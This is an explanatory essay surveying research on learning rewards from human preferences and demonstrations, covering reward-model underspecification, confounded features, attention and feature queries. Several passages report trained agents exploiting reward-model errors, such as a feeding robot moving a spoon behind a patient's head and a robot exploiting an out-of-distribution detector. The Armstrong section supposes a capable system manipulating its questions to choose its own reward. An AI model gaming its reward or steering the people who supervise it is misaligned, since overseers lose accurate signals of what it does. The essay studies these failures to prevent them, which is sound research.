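The held-out pairs came from 60 new trajectories, which the researchers generated in the same way as the training set. Such a test checks whether the network has learned the pattern in that kind of data, and the signed distance is part of the pattern. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out that data from the training distribution cannot distinguish between functions that all do nearly perfectly on it. If two reward models each get at most a share ε of the pairs wrong, they can disagree on at most 2ε of them, because at least one must be wrong whenever they disagree. Two models with the Feeding accuracy of 97.6% therefore disagree on at most 4.8% of the test pairs, even if one of them would lead the robot to put the spoon behind the patient's head.

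Optimisation then makes the rare disagreements between the learned and true rewards common. Once the spoon is at the mouth, the true reward for distance is at its maximum, so the robot can increase the learned reward further only where the two differ.

The mistake can start very small. In the Reacher training data, the arm's rotation speed was slightly positively correlated with the true reward, and the network gave it a slight positive weight. Suppose this weight is 0.01 and speeds in the recordings go up to 10. Speed then adds at most 0.1 to the reward and rarely changes which trajectory scores higher. But an arm spinning at 500 would gain 5. The robot in the experiment folded its arm and spun very fast. A 2026 experiment with boxes, described later, reproduces this kind of failure with colour and size.

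### Distractors, larger networks, noise and missing information

In Reacher, the speed of rotation, the joint angles and the target's coordinates are distractor features. The robot did far better when Tien and colleagues removed all of them, and the more they left in, the worse it did. Removing distractor features failed in Feeding because the true reward does depend on the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The network had the right feature but learned the wrong function of it, so sorting the features into relevant and irrelevant ones would not have prevented the mistake.

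A larger network did not reliably help either. Only Feeding with the largest dataset improved steadily as the network grew. In one comparison, the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than the smaller one's on the training data (a distance of 0.210 compared with 0.233), but it generalised worse and was farther from the true reward on the states that robots reached during practice (0.707 compared with 0.598).

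Noisy labels had a similar effect. The researchers tried randomly flipped answers, answers that gave more weight to the end of a trajectory, skipped pairs, and answers sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, which mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Accuracy stayed high in these tests while behaviour got much worse. One reward model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. One possible reason is that Bradley–Terry noise mostly affects pairs with similar rewards, and a few of those pairs may be all that distinguishes two explanations of the answers.

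Hiding a relevant feature did the most obvious damage. When the reward model in Feeding had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4% of the time. When the reward model had this information, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward model needed this information. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, probably because this comparison used a larger network. If so, the size of the network could determine whether the same preferences produce a good feeding robot or a bad one.

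Itch Scratching was hard for another reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, far enough from the previous contact, and without too much force, so the network had to learn a conjunction of conditions. It received all the measurements it needed to do this, but more data, a larger network, perfect labels and removing distractors all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a ready-made feature indicating whether a scratch counted. A neural network can in principle build such a feature, but several simpler correlations fitted the preferences well enough.

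Two attempted fixes also failed. The first penalised the robot for leaving the region covered by the training data. It relied on a second network, trained to recognise unfamiliar states, and the robot seemed to exploit that network's errors as well. The second added comparisons of the robot's new behaviour. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers recorded ten attempts by the current robot, compared them with one another and with the older trajectories, and continued training. The robot still behaved poorly, even though test error stayed low. This is surprising, since a comparison between a spoon at the mouth and one behind the head should count heavily against the signed distance. Perhaps each round corrected one mistake while the robot found another. The researchers call this test preliminary, and it doesn't establish that new comparisons are unhelpful.

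### Getting more from a fixed set of recordings

Sometimes nobody can record new behaviour, because a failed attempt would be dangerous or expensive. In offline preference learning, people compare recordings that already exist, and the robot acts only after the reward model is finished. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti studied confounds in this setting in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, using six small grid worlds. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stays there, still water is a good sign of success, but an agent that learns to value still water can stop anywhere. In the other three, the confound is the position of the goal or the colour of a key, which is the same in 90% of the training environments.

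The IMPEC method builds a ranking of recordings. It keeps a probability distribution over the reward network's weights and picks the recording whose place in the ranking would most reduce uncertainty about those weights. It then finds that place by asking for comparisons with recordings already in the ranking. With 30 recordings in the ranking, about five comparisons are enough if the method halves the remaining range each time. The other preferences follow by transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, the method can infer that A beats C without asking.

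IMPEC had a higher average score than ordinary preference learning in all six tasks, although every method did badly in one of them. In the lava task, where the agent must also avoid dangerous squares, IMPEC averaged 17.65 and ordinary preference learning 8.70. With only five runs per task, the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.01 in one task, between 0.08 and 0.10 in three, and higher in the other two. In a separate test with 25 runs of each method, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary preference learning six times (p = 0.08). A method that chose informative pairs without building a ranking also failed six times.

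Chen and colleagues also report that the ordinary method needed ten times as much data to become as consistent as IMPEC, based on 1,500 pairs against the 150 that IMPEC started from. But IMPEC used another 150 questions to build its ranking, so it reduced the number of human answers by a factor of five. A ranking is also more vulnerable to mistakes, because one wrong answer can misplace a recording and produce many false preferences. Ranking also can't make up for missing recordings. If the water were still at the goal and nowhere else in all the recordings, ranking them would not rule out either explanation.

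### Letting a random seed decide

When the data fit two explanations equally well, something else determines which one a model learns. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that for language models this can be the random seed used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models that differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained each model five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

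The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% for summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% for helpful chatbot answers, with standard deviations below one percentage point. The researchers then used the reward models to pick the best of several candidate texts. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose from the same 16 candidates, they picked different texts more than half the time. A reward model also gave the texts it picked much higher scores than models with other pretraining seeds did, and this gap persisted at larger sizes.

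Equal accuracy means less here than it did for the robots, because two models that are each right 71.4% of the time could disagree on as many as 57% of the test pairs. Some of the disagreement may therefore have existed before any optimisation. The stronger evidence is that the disagreement grew as a language model was trained to score highly on one of the reward models. The reward models' rankings of its outputs became less alike, especially between different pretraining seeds. An earlier version of the work, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, reports that even picking the best of several candidates favours texts on which the reward models are more likely to disagree.

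Averaging several reward models improved summaries, but it failed where all the models had made the same mistake. For summaries, five models with different pretraining seeds picked texts that beat the original model's output 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared a pretraining seed and 85.3% for a single model. Changing the seed can produce models that explain the preferences differently, but it doesn't ensure that they differ on the relevant feature. In the chatbot data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the average of five reward models, about half of the answers were lists.

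### Keeping the explanations apart

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposes that a machine should notice when several interpretations fit equally well and keep track of them. He calls the wider problem concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations where the features that used to go with it no longer occur together. *Reward splintering for AI design* gives the example of an AI that gets a reward when people click a button to say that they are happy with a conversation. In its training data, the people who click also smile, so either the click or the smile could have been what the reward was meant to encourage. Later, some people smile and leave without clicking, and others are bored and click at random.

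To detect this, Armstrong suggests giving more weight to candidate rewards that fit the labelled data and are simple. The machine then compares the average reward it could get by maximising each candidate separately with the reward it could get from a single plan that maximises their weighted mix. Suppose the spoon can move from 20 cm in front of the mouth to 20 cm behind it, and both candidates have equal weight. The signed distance has a maximum of 20 and the other candidate a maximum of 0, so the average is 10. The equal mix is never higher than 0, and the gap of 10 is a warning. If the spoon couldn't pass the mouth, both candidates would have their maximum there and the gap would be zero.

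The robot can then act cautiously, for instance by scoring each position with whichever candidate is lower. In the example, this correctly puts the spoon at the mouth. But the result can change if a constant is added to one candidate's scores, and the Bradley–Terry model can't detect such a constant because it uses only differences in reward. Adding 50 to every score of the absolute-distance candidate would change none of its predictions, but the signed-distance candidate would then be lower everywhere, and the cautious robot would put the spoon 20 cm behind the mouth. Eisenstein and colleagues met the same problem when they combined reward models, and dealt with it by training each model to keep the sum of the two rewards in a pair close to zero. Even so, taking the minimum usually worked less well than other ways of combining the models.

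The machine could instead ask people what they want. Armstrong wants it to pick the question that best separates candidate rewards that fit well but are hard to satisfy together. For the spoon, one comparison between the mouth and the back of the head would be enough. He also describes how this could fail in a much more capable system. If the machine can predict that one question would lead people to endorse one reward and another question a different one, it is close to choosing its own reward. He suggests using labelled examples to train it to avoid manipulative questions, but accepts that human feedback would eventually stop being a check. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says that how easily human values can be extended to new situations is "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one".

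### Training models to disagree

DivDis, a method from Lee and colleagues, does something similar. They illustrate it with pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could use either the animal or the background. DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which must label the training pictures correctly. The heads also make predictions on unlabelled pictures from the new setting, including cows on sand, and training pushes these predictions towards statistical independence. It doesn't simply reward disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree with it completely while using the same feature. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right.

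This worked well in tests where the confound was complete. In one, pictures of water birds always had water in the background and those of land birds had land. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 82.4% for DivDis, compared with 34.8% for two models trained separately. With four labelled pictures from the new setting, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128. The separately trained models failed for much the same reason as the averaged reward models, because nothing in their training stopped both from using the easier feature.

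The unlabelled pictures are essential because they determine which features can vary separately. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong illustrates this with images of two identical digits, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but each curve of each digit could also be used to classify the images. Some of these alternatives are worth separating only if the unlabelled examples include images whose parts don't match. For the feeding robot, someone would have to include states with the spoon behind the head before the robot had learned to move it there.

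*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) later confirmed this weakness. It tested DivDis and a similar method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), and found both highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data. For example, suppose the animal and the background point to different labels in 100 of 1,000 unlabelled pictures. If both labels are equally common, two independent heads disagree on about 500 pictures, so DivDis pushes for about 400 disagreements that neither feature can explain. The method from *Agree to Disagree* pushes for disagreement on all 1,000.

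In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this. Their method, ACE, trains the heads to disagree only on a chosen share of the unlabelled examples, taking those where they already disagree most. On six image and text datasets, the researchers varied the share of examples in which the two features conflicted from 10% to 100%. DivDis did best when the features conflicted in half the examples, and its rival did best when they conflicted in all of them. ACE set to 10% outperformed both when the true share was 10%, but became less accurate as the share rose. Set to 50%, it did best when the true share was 50% or more and poorly below that. So the user still has to know roughly how often the features conflict. The researchers offer a way to estimate this from the training process, but they chose its threshold using the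 correct answers. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, partly funded the work, so an independent test would be useful.

These experiments all used labelled pictures or texts, not comparisons between trajectories. The principle should carry over, but the number of possible explanations may be a bigger problem for robots. Daniels and colleagues warn that disagreement alone is not always enough, because heads can disagree by using unrelated features. For instance, two reward models for the feeding robot might disagree about the angle of its elbow but both reward it for moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

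## A coffee cup carried at varying distances from a laptop

In the cases so far, the learner usually went wrong because features changed together. A feature that changes on its own can be ambiguous too. Suppose the owner demonstrates the task by guiding the robot's arm through the whole motion ten times. She keeps the cup upright every time, but it passes the laptop at 10 cm on one trip and 50 cm on another. Perhaps she doesn't mind how close the coffee comes to the laptop, or perhaps she minds a great deal but keeping the cup level took all her concentration. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use almost the same example in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, and point out that current methods take inconsistent behaviour as a sign that a feature is unimportant.

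### Importance and attention

Their model gives each feature two numbers. The weight θ is its importance to the owner, and β is how much attention she paid to it while demonstrating. The probability that she produces a trajectory τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ)),

where φ_i(τ) is the value of feature i for that trajectory and the sum runs over all the features. With only two trajectories to choose from, this is the Bradley–Terry model with each weight multiplied by attention.

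Since β and θ enter the formula only as a product, the demonstrations can reveal only the product. Take two trajectories that score 0.7 and 0.2 for distance from the laptop and are otherwise the same, and two possible owners:

| | Importance θ | Attention β | Product | Chance of the farther trajectory | Chance with full attention (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares, but distracted | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
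| Hardly cares | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

As with the weights for size and colour, more data of the same kind would never distinguish the two owners. If β is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about θ. Merker and colleagues call a feature underspecified when, for this reason, the demonstrations provide little information about it.

Economists have long known about this problem. In *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, Caplin (2016) starts from a 1960 observation by Block and Marschak and notes that ordinary choice data mix what people value with what they perceive. Survey researchers have faced the problem too. Many estimated how many people ignore an attribute by sorting respondents into two groups, one that gives the attribute zero weight and one whose members all give it the same non-zero weight. One such analysis implied that 90% of respondents ignored cost. In *It's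 not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) argued that the zero group also includes people who care a little. When they let the non-zero weight vary from person to person, the estimated share who ignored an attribute fell substantially in all three of their datasets, in some cases to zero.

We can separate how important a feature is to people from how much they attend to it only if their attention changes. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that, under its model, an analyst can recover both if the analyst observes people's choices for different subsets of the attributes, as when online shoppers filter products by rating or delivery time. A robot can try something similar by naming a feature and asking its owner to think about it, but it first needs to work out which feature to name.

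### Finding the underspecified features

Merker and colleagues' method first computes the variance of each feature across the demonstrations. Three trips that score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91 for uprightness have a variance of 0.0001, while scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for distance from the laptop have a variance of 0.09. A person who is attending to a feature and cares about it should produce similar values each time, so high variance suggests that the person either didn't care about the feature or wasn't attending to it.

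What counts as high variance depends on the feature and the scene, so the robot needs two reference distributions for each feature, one for its variance when people attend to it and one for when they don't. The researchers built these by simulation. Four features give 16 possible sets of attended features, and for each set they generated 20 demonstrations, with a large β for the attended features and a β of zero for the rest. They then repeatedly drew ten demonstrations at random, computed the variances, and fitted a curve to the results.

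The robot then scores every possible set of underspecified features. Suppose that the observed variance is 6 times as likely under neglect as under attention for the laptop, and that this ratio is 0.5 for height above the table, 0.2 for distance from a person, and 0.1 for uprightness. Relative to the hypothesis that nothing was neglected, "only the laptop" scores 6, and "the laptop and the table" scores 6 × 0.5 = 3. If all 16 sets were equally likely beforehand, "only the laptop" would have a probability of 43%, the highest of any set, and the robot would act on it. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the variances are independent once the robot knows which features had attention, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated in practice.

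An unimportant feature, such as distance from an apple, also varies widely, so variance alone can't distinguish it from an important feature that the owner neglected. Before checking the variances, the robot therefore removes features that a language model, GPT-5.2, judges irrelevant. The model receives a description of the task and must answer whether a typical person would expect ignoring the feature to commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome. If this is unclear, it must answer no.

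The owner then hears which feature is still uncertain, such as distance from the laptop, and gives a few more demonstrations with that feature in mind. To estimate θ from both sets, the algorithm assumes that β is low for the laptop and high for everything else in the original demonstrations, and the other way round in the new ones. Suppose full attention counts as β = 1. If the product of β and θ for the laptop rises from 0.4 to 4 in the new demonstrations, θ is 4. If it stays at 0.4, the owner hardly cares about the laptop. But if θ is 4 and her attention rises only to 0.5, the product will be 2, and the robot will underestimate the laptop's importance by half.

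### The simulation and the real arm

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup across a table with a laptop and a person nearby. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that left one or two features underspecified, then up to five more about whatever features the robot named. The researchers measured success as the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, scaled to the range of true rewards.

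Asking about the features with suspicious variance worked better than asking about random ones in all four cases with one underspecified feature. The advantage was smaller for height above the table, because trajectories that respected the other three features often stayed low anyway. With two underspecified features, the advantage depended on the pair of features. The method also did well with four irrelevant objects added. The conditions favoured the method, since the simulated teachers followed the formula it assumes and had a β of exactly zero for the neglected features.

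In the user study, 12 participants worked with a real robot arm. Each person tried three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform its learned motion, and after a message that named the underspecified feature. The researchers told everyone the four goals: keep the mug upright, low, away from the laptop and away from people. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks, one with distance from a person underspecified and the other with distance from the laptop underspecified. The message always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could detect the underspecified feature from human demonstrations.

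The learned reward improved by 0.021 after the message. It got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot. These are small changes on a scale from roughly 0 to 1, and they depended on the weighting. Only the demonstrations that followed a message received the special values of β. Without the weighting, those demonstrations also made the reward worse, by 0.017. Merker and colleagues found no significant differences between the three conditions when they applied the weighting to all of them. So most of the measured gain came from specifying for the algorithm what the new demonstrations were about, rather than from better demonstrations. The message still matters, because without it there is little reason to assume that people were attending to the right feature.

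Participants did change what they attended to. Each condition had 24 cases (12 people on two tasks). People emphasised only other features in one case after hearing the message, four cases with no guidance, and nine cases after watching the robot. Seeing a mistake did not reliably help people identify its cause. Five participants preferred the message, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

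The wording was also ambiguous. Some people took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" to mean that they should show a safe working distance, and moved closer to the laptop than before. Others moved as far away as they could. The average distance hardly changed, but the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.062 with no guidance to 0.137. If a robot pooled demonstrations from several people, its variance test could misclassify this disagreement as inattention. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people a picture of the intended behaviour along with the name of the feature.

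### Asking for comparisons instead

More demonstrations mean more work for an owner who has already found it hard to control everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) keep the detection step from their earlier paper but ask the owner to compare pairs of trajectories instead.

The robot could simply start from the weights it learned from the demonstrations. But if the owner neglected the laptop, those weights may be confidently wrong, and the robot will waste its first few questions correcting them. The new method edits them first. It sorts the features into three blocks, and gives each a different prior, meaning a distribution over its weights before any comparisons. The researchers call the result the informed prior. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

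| | Uprightness | Distance from laptop | Distance from apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Well demonstrated | Underspecified | Irrelevant |
| Weight from demonstrations | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |
| Change | Keep | Flatten | Shrink to zero |
| Informed prior | 0.6 ± 0.1 | No value favoured | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

The only other constraint is that the whole list of weights, treated as a vector, can't be longer than 1.

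The robot then picks the question with the greatest information gain, which is the uncertainty about the owner's answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew her weights. Suppose it considers two possibilities equally likely: she cares a lot about the laptop and would choose the farther of two motions 95% of the time, or she doesn't care and would choose at random. Overall, the chance that she picks the farther one is 72.5%, so the uncertainty about her answer is 0.85 bits. If the robot knew which possibility was true, the uncertainty would be 0.29 bits if she cares and 1 bit if she doesn't, or 0.64 on average. The information gain is the difference, 0.21 bits.

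The robot would learn nothing here from a pair that differs only in tilt, because both possibilities predict the same answer. It would also learn nothing from a pair of identical motions, even though her answer would be completely unpredictable. Because the informed prior leaves most of the uncertainty in the laptop weight, this rule tends to select pairs that differ in distance from the laptop, without anyone having to program the robot to ask about that feature.

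The robot can also name the underspecified feature and ask the owner to focus on it. The algorithm then sets β to zero for every other feature, so it interprets her answer as if those features did not exist.

The researchers tested the informed prior in two simulated scenes, one with the coffee cup and one in which the arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. Varying which one or two features were underspecified gave 20 configurations. Without any instruction about what to focus on, the informed prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The headline figure of "up to 30.8%" is the largest gap, which occurred after four questions in the stove scene, when distance from the person and the direction of the utensil were both underspecified. A version that only shrank the irrelevant features improved less, so much of the benefit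 came from discarding misleading evidence about the underspecified ones.

Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions, with or without the informed prior and with or without the instruction. The prior and the instruction each improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001), and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains. People found the questions easier with the instruction, and rated their workload at about 17 out of 100, compared with 25 without it. Their rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly. They rated physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 among people in the earlier study who gave demonstrations on the real arm after a message, but their overall workload was not significantly lower than that group's.

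A simulated teacher supplied the demonstrations instead of the participants, and the researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of the features. The study is good evidence that people can answer such questions usefully, but neither study tested the whole process, from a person's flawed demonstrations to a corrected reward.

### A feature that never changes

Suppose the laptop stands at the far end of the desk during all ten demonstrations, and every natural route passes it at about 80 cm. The owner has not shown how close is too close, but the distance varies little, so the robot concludes that she attended to it. Merker and colleagues list features that "remain constant" among the causes of underspecification, and their model covers this case with a β near zero. Their detection step misses it because it looks for features that vary a lot. The simulations in both papers did not test this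 failure, because they created underspecified features by setting β to zero, which lets the feature vary.

Reference distributions specific to the scene would help a little. If the distance can hardly change on this desk, its variance will be low whether or not anyone attends to it. The ratio of the two likelihoods will then be close to 1, and the robot should treat the variance as uninformative. With a flat prior, it would have no reason to choose between "attended" and "underspecified", and choosing the most probable set would hide that uncertainty.

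The result depends on how the robot learned its weights. If it takes into account that no available motion could have changed the distance, the demonstrations leave the laptop weight uncertain. Putting the feature in the "keep" block then preserves that uncertainty, and the robot can still ask about it. But if it compares the demonstrations with trajectories from other desks, a steady 80 cm looks like a deliberate choice, so the robot will stay confident in a weight that the owner never demonstrated.

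A confound can also hide inattention. If a vase stands beside the laptop and the owner carefully avoids only the vase, her distance from the laptop will be steady too, and the robot will count both features as attended. A less serious error is a false alarm, where the robot asks an unnecessary question. This can happen when an owner wants at least 30 cm of clearance but doesn't care about the exact distance beyond that, so her distances vary widely. With the informed prior, a false alarm also discards a good weight. In the coffee scene, wrongly flagging a well-demonstrated feature gave the robot a worse starting reward, and it needed several answers to recover.

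### A feature the language model discards

Suppose the bowl on the table is an heirloom, and the owner wants the arm to stay away from it. The language model must judge what a typical person would consider necessary, and answer no if in doubt, so it could easily discard the bowl. In the method that asks for demonstrations, the bowl would then never reach the detection step, and the robot would never ask about it, however much its distance varied.

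The method that asks for comparisons leaves only slightly more room for correction. It queries the language model ten times about each feature. If most answers call the feature irrelevant, the method holds its weight near zero, more tightly when the majority is larger. If the typical well-demonstrated feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, a unanimous vote gives the bowl a weight of 0 ± 0.1. A six-to-four vote gives 0 ± 0.13, so a nearly even split has almost the same effect as a unanimous vote. A true weight of 0.5 would be five standard deviations from zero after a unanimous vote and about four after a six-to-four vote.

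Comparisons could still correct this if the owner kept choosing the motion that avoided the bowl. But the robot has little uncertainty about the bowl, and so little reason to pick pairs that would reveal her preference. If it also tells her to focus on the laptop, it sets β for the bowl to zero, and no answer can directly increase the bowl's weight.

The simulations could not measure how often this would happen to real people, because the researchers gave every extra object a true weight of zero. The filter probably recognises common concerns well and unusual ones worst, but unusual concerns are a large part of why a robot needs to learn from its owner. Merker and colleagues propose asking people whether an uncertain feature matters before collecting more demonstrations, which is similar to the questions about individual features in the next section. This would help only if the robot also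 asked about features that the language model had rejected.

### Answers about one feature only

The instruction to focus on the laptop relies on people being able to ignore everything else. In the study with the real arm, people's demonstrations did become less consistent on the unnamed features, but in 11 of the 24 cases people said they had emphasised other features as well as the named one.

Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, measured the effect of naming an attribute in an experiment with known true preferences. Participants repeatedly chose between two options, one of which had six attributes (three types of coin and three coloured boxes). Each attribute added a known amount to their payment, but changes of equal value affected their choices very unequally. A message stating the value of one attribute, which most participants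 already knew, made their choices 69% more responsive to that attribute and 10% less responsive to the others. This result suggests that naming one feature reduces attention to the others without eliminating it, although the message was gentler than an instruction to focus.

The robot can learn the wrong preference if its owner still pays attention to features other than the one it names. Suppose it shows her one motion that keeps the cup far from the laptop but tilted, and another that keeps it near the laptop but upright. It asks her to focus on the distance from the laptop, but she picks the upright motion because she can't bring herself to spill the coffee. The algorithm has set β for uprightness to zero, so it infers that she prefers the cup near the laptop. The rule for choosing questions doesn't prevent this, because with β at zero it ignores differences in every other feature. Such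 mistakes can't have dominated in the user study, since the instruction improved the results there, but pairs that differ only in the named feature would be safer.

Even if she follows the instruction perfectly, her answers don't show how much clearance from the laptop is worth a given amount of tilt. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for uprightness and 0.6 for the laptop, a vector of length 1. If she picks the farther motion every time, more consistently than the model predicts, the laptop weight may rise to 0.9. The uprightness weight can then be at most √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44, so the robot now gives the laptop at least twice as much weight as uprightness, although she never compared the two.

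Merker and colleagues found signs of this in simulation. With one underspecified feature, the combination of informed prior and instruction did best after a few questions, then got worse with more answers. Adding the instruction to the standard method, without the informed prior, lowered its eventual performance in every setting, even when the instruction named the right feature. Real people, however, did better with the instruction after ten questions, with or without the informed prior. This may be because simulated people weigh every feature without effort, so an instruction to focus only takes information away. Some participants noticed a drawback to the instruction. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

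Conlon's experiment shows how large the distortion can be, and one way to reduce it. Choices made after a message about a coin would suggest that people valued the boxes 31% as much as the coins, while choices made after a message about a box would suggest 147%. Comparing the response to coins after a coin message with the response to boxes after a box message gave an estimate within 11% of the truth. This works if both messages produce the same amount of attention, which they roughly did in his experiment. The robot that asks for more demonstrations relies on a similar assumption, but it names only the underspecified feature. If the owner pays more attention to the laptop after the message than she paid to uprightness without prompting, the robot will overestimate the laptop's importance.

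The robot could instead use the instruction for the first few questions to find out whether the laptop matters, then drop it and ask about pairs that trade clearance against tilt. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the instruction like this, but have not tested when to do it or whether changing it partway through would confuse people. The robot also needs suitable pairs to show. In their kitchen demonstration, an arm carried a knife near a stove and a cat. Few of the available motions stayed clear of both, so comparisons that could teach the robot to balance the two were rare.

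## Choosing mushrooms and saying which features mattered

The robots in Merker and colleagues' studies work out which feature is uncertain and tell the owner to think about it. Alternatively, the learner can ask the person, after a comparison, which feature made the difference. This is the most direct kind of feature query. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) added this question to comparisons between robot trajectories. Researchers had already used similar questions to train classifiers and to teach robots skills from demonstrations.

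Their robot was a simulated car that had to learn how its passenger wanted it to drive. Demonstrations would have been a poor guide, because earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that people think they want a car to drive as they do but actually prefer a more defensive one. So the passenger watched two drives through the same traffic and picked the better one. The car then asked which feature was "most responsible for the difference in your preference". The seven possible answers were closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance from other cars, speed, being in the right-hand lane, and not reversing.

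### What one answer adds

The car's algorithm assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributed most to the difference in reward. If w_f is the weight of feature f and Δφ_f is the difference between the two drives on that feature, the chance that the passenger names f is

P(f) = exp(β w_f |Δφ_f|) / Σ exp(β w_i |Δφ_i|),

where the sum runs over all the features. Here β measures how accurately people answer such questions, and a β of zero means that they answer at random. A passenger who cares about speed is unlikely to name it after watching two equally fast drives.

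The size and colour example shows why this helps. When a person preferred a large red object to a small blue one, three different sets of weights predicted the choice equally well. Suppose the three are equally likely at first, β is 1, and the person answers "size":

| Weights (size, colour) | Chance of preferring large red | Chance of answering "size" | Probability after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
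| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 59% |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 8% |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 33% |

The comparison doesn't distinguish between the three explanations, but the feature answer does. Choosing one of seven features can provide up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, while a comparison provides at most one.

The algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the two answers, as if they were independent once the weights are known. So someone can misjudge which drive is better and still provide useful information about the feature. But the algorithm also accepts odd combinations, such as a passenger who prefers the first drive because of its speed although the second had the better speed. Basu and colleagues mention a stricter version that would rule these out. Their formula also needs care with signs, because as printed it makes a feature with a strong negative weight the least likely answer. When they estimated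 β from real answers, they avoided this by using only the size of each feature's contribution.

### The simulated car and its passengers

The researchers ran simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions, which the algorithm chose from a pool of 7,000. Adding feature queries brought the learned weights closer to the true ones, and the resulting drives earned more of the true reward. Both improvements held whether the simulated passengers made no mistakes or realistic ones. When the feature answers were random, the method did about as well as comparisons alone.

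The researchers ran a pilot with a few people to find out what "realistic" meant, and noticed that people made more accurate comparisons when they also had to name a feature. The estimated accuracy parameter for comparisons was 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without them. For two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5, this means people would pick the better one 94% of the time with feature queries and 69% of the time without. Thinking about features may help people compare, and most participants thought it did. But with feature queries, the algorithm also tended to choose pairs that differed in very few features. These pairs may be easier to judge and are less confounded, so some of the benefit may come from the pairs rather than the extra question.

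People can't always say which feature mattered, so the researchers also tested an "I don't know" option. They simulated passengers who used it when all the features had contributed about equally. For one set of true weights, skipping these questions raised the probability that the algorithm finally assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. Oddly, this probability fell to 0.23 when the algorithm accounted for possible skips when choosing questions. The researchers suspect that their rule for choosing questions works badly with this model of skipping.

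Ten students with at least a year of driving experience then taught the car, using 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature query they could skip. For each student, the researchers learned one reward from each set and showed the two resulting drives in ten new traffic situations. Students chose the drive based on feature queries 74% of the time. Asking them to choose is a sensible test, since nobody knows a real passenger's true weights. But both methods used the same number of pairs, so the feature queries provided up to twice as many answers. The study doesn't show whether 20 extra comparisons would have helped as much.

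### Mushrooms, flights and a second loss

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, which Andi Peng, Yuying Sun, Tianmin Shu and David Abel presented in July 2024, collects more detail about each pair. In its main task, a person teaches a computer which mushrooms are worth picking. A mushroom has six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. The person says which of two mushrooms she prefers, then compares them one feature at a time, saying, for example, which one's colour she prefers. In the full method, she also describes in her own words which features mattered to her choice.

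The reward model is a weighted sum, so it can score each feature separately. Training minimises

(1 − β) × comparison loss + β × feature loss.

In this formula, β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the feature answers count. Both losses use the Bradley–Terry formula and are large when the model gives a low probability to the person's answer. Suppose the model scores mushroom A 1 point higher than B for both colour and shape. The person prefers A overall and prefers its colour, but prefers B's shape. The comparison loss is −ln σ(2) = 0.13, because the model already predicts her overall choice well. The feature loss is −ln σ(1) − ln σ(−1) = 0.31 + 1.31 = 1.63, mostly due to the mistake about shape. With β at 0.5, which worked best in the experiments, the total is 0.88. Training on the comparison alone would have done very little to correct the mistake about shape.

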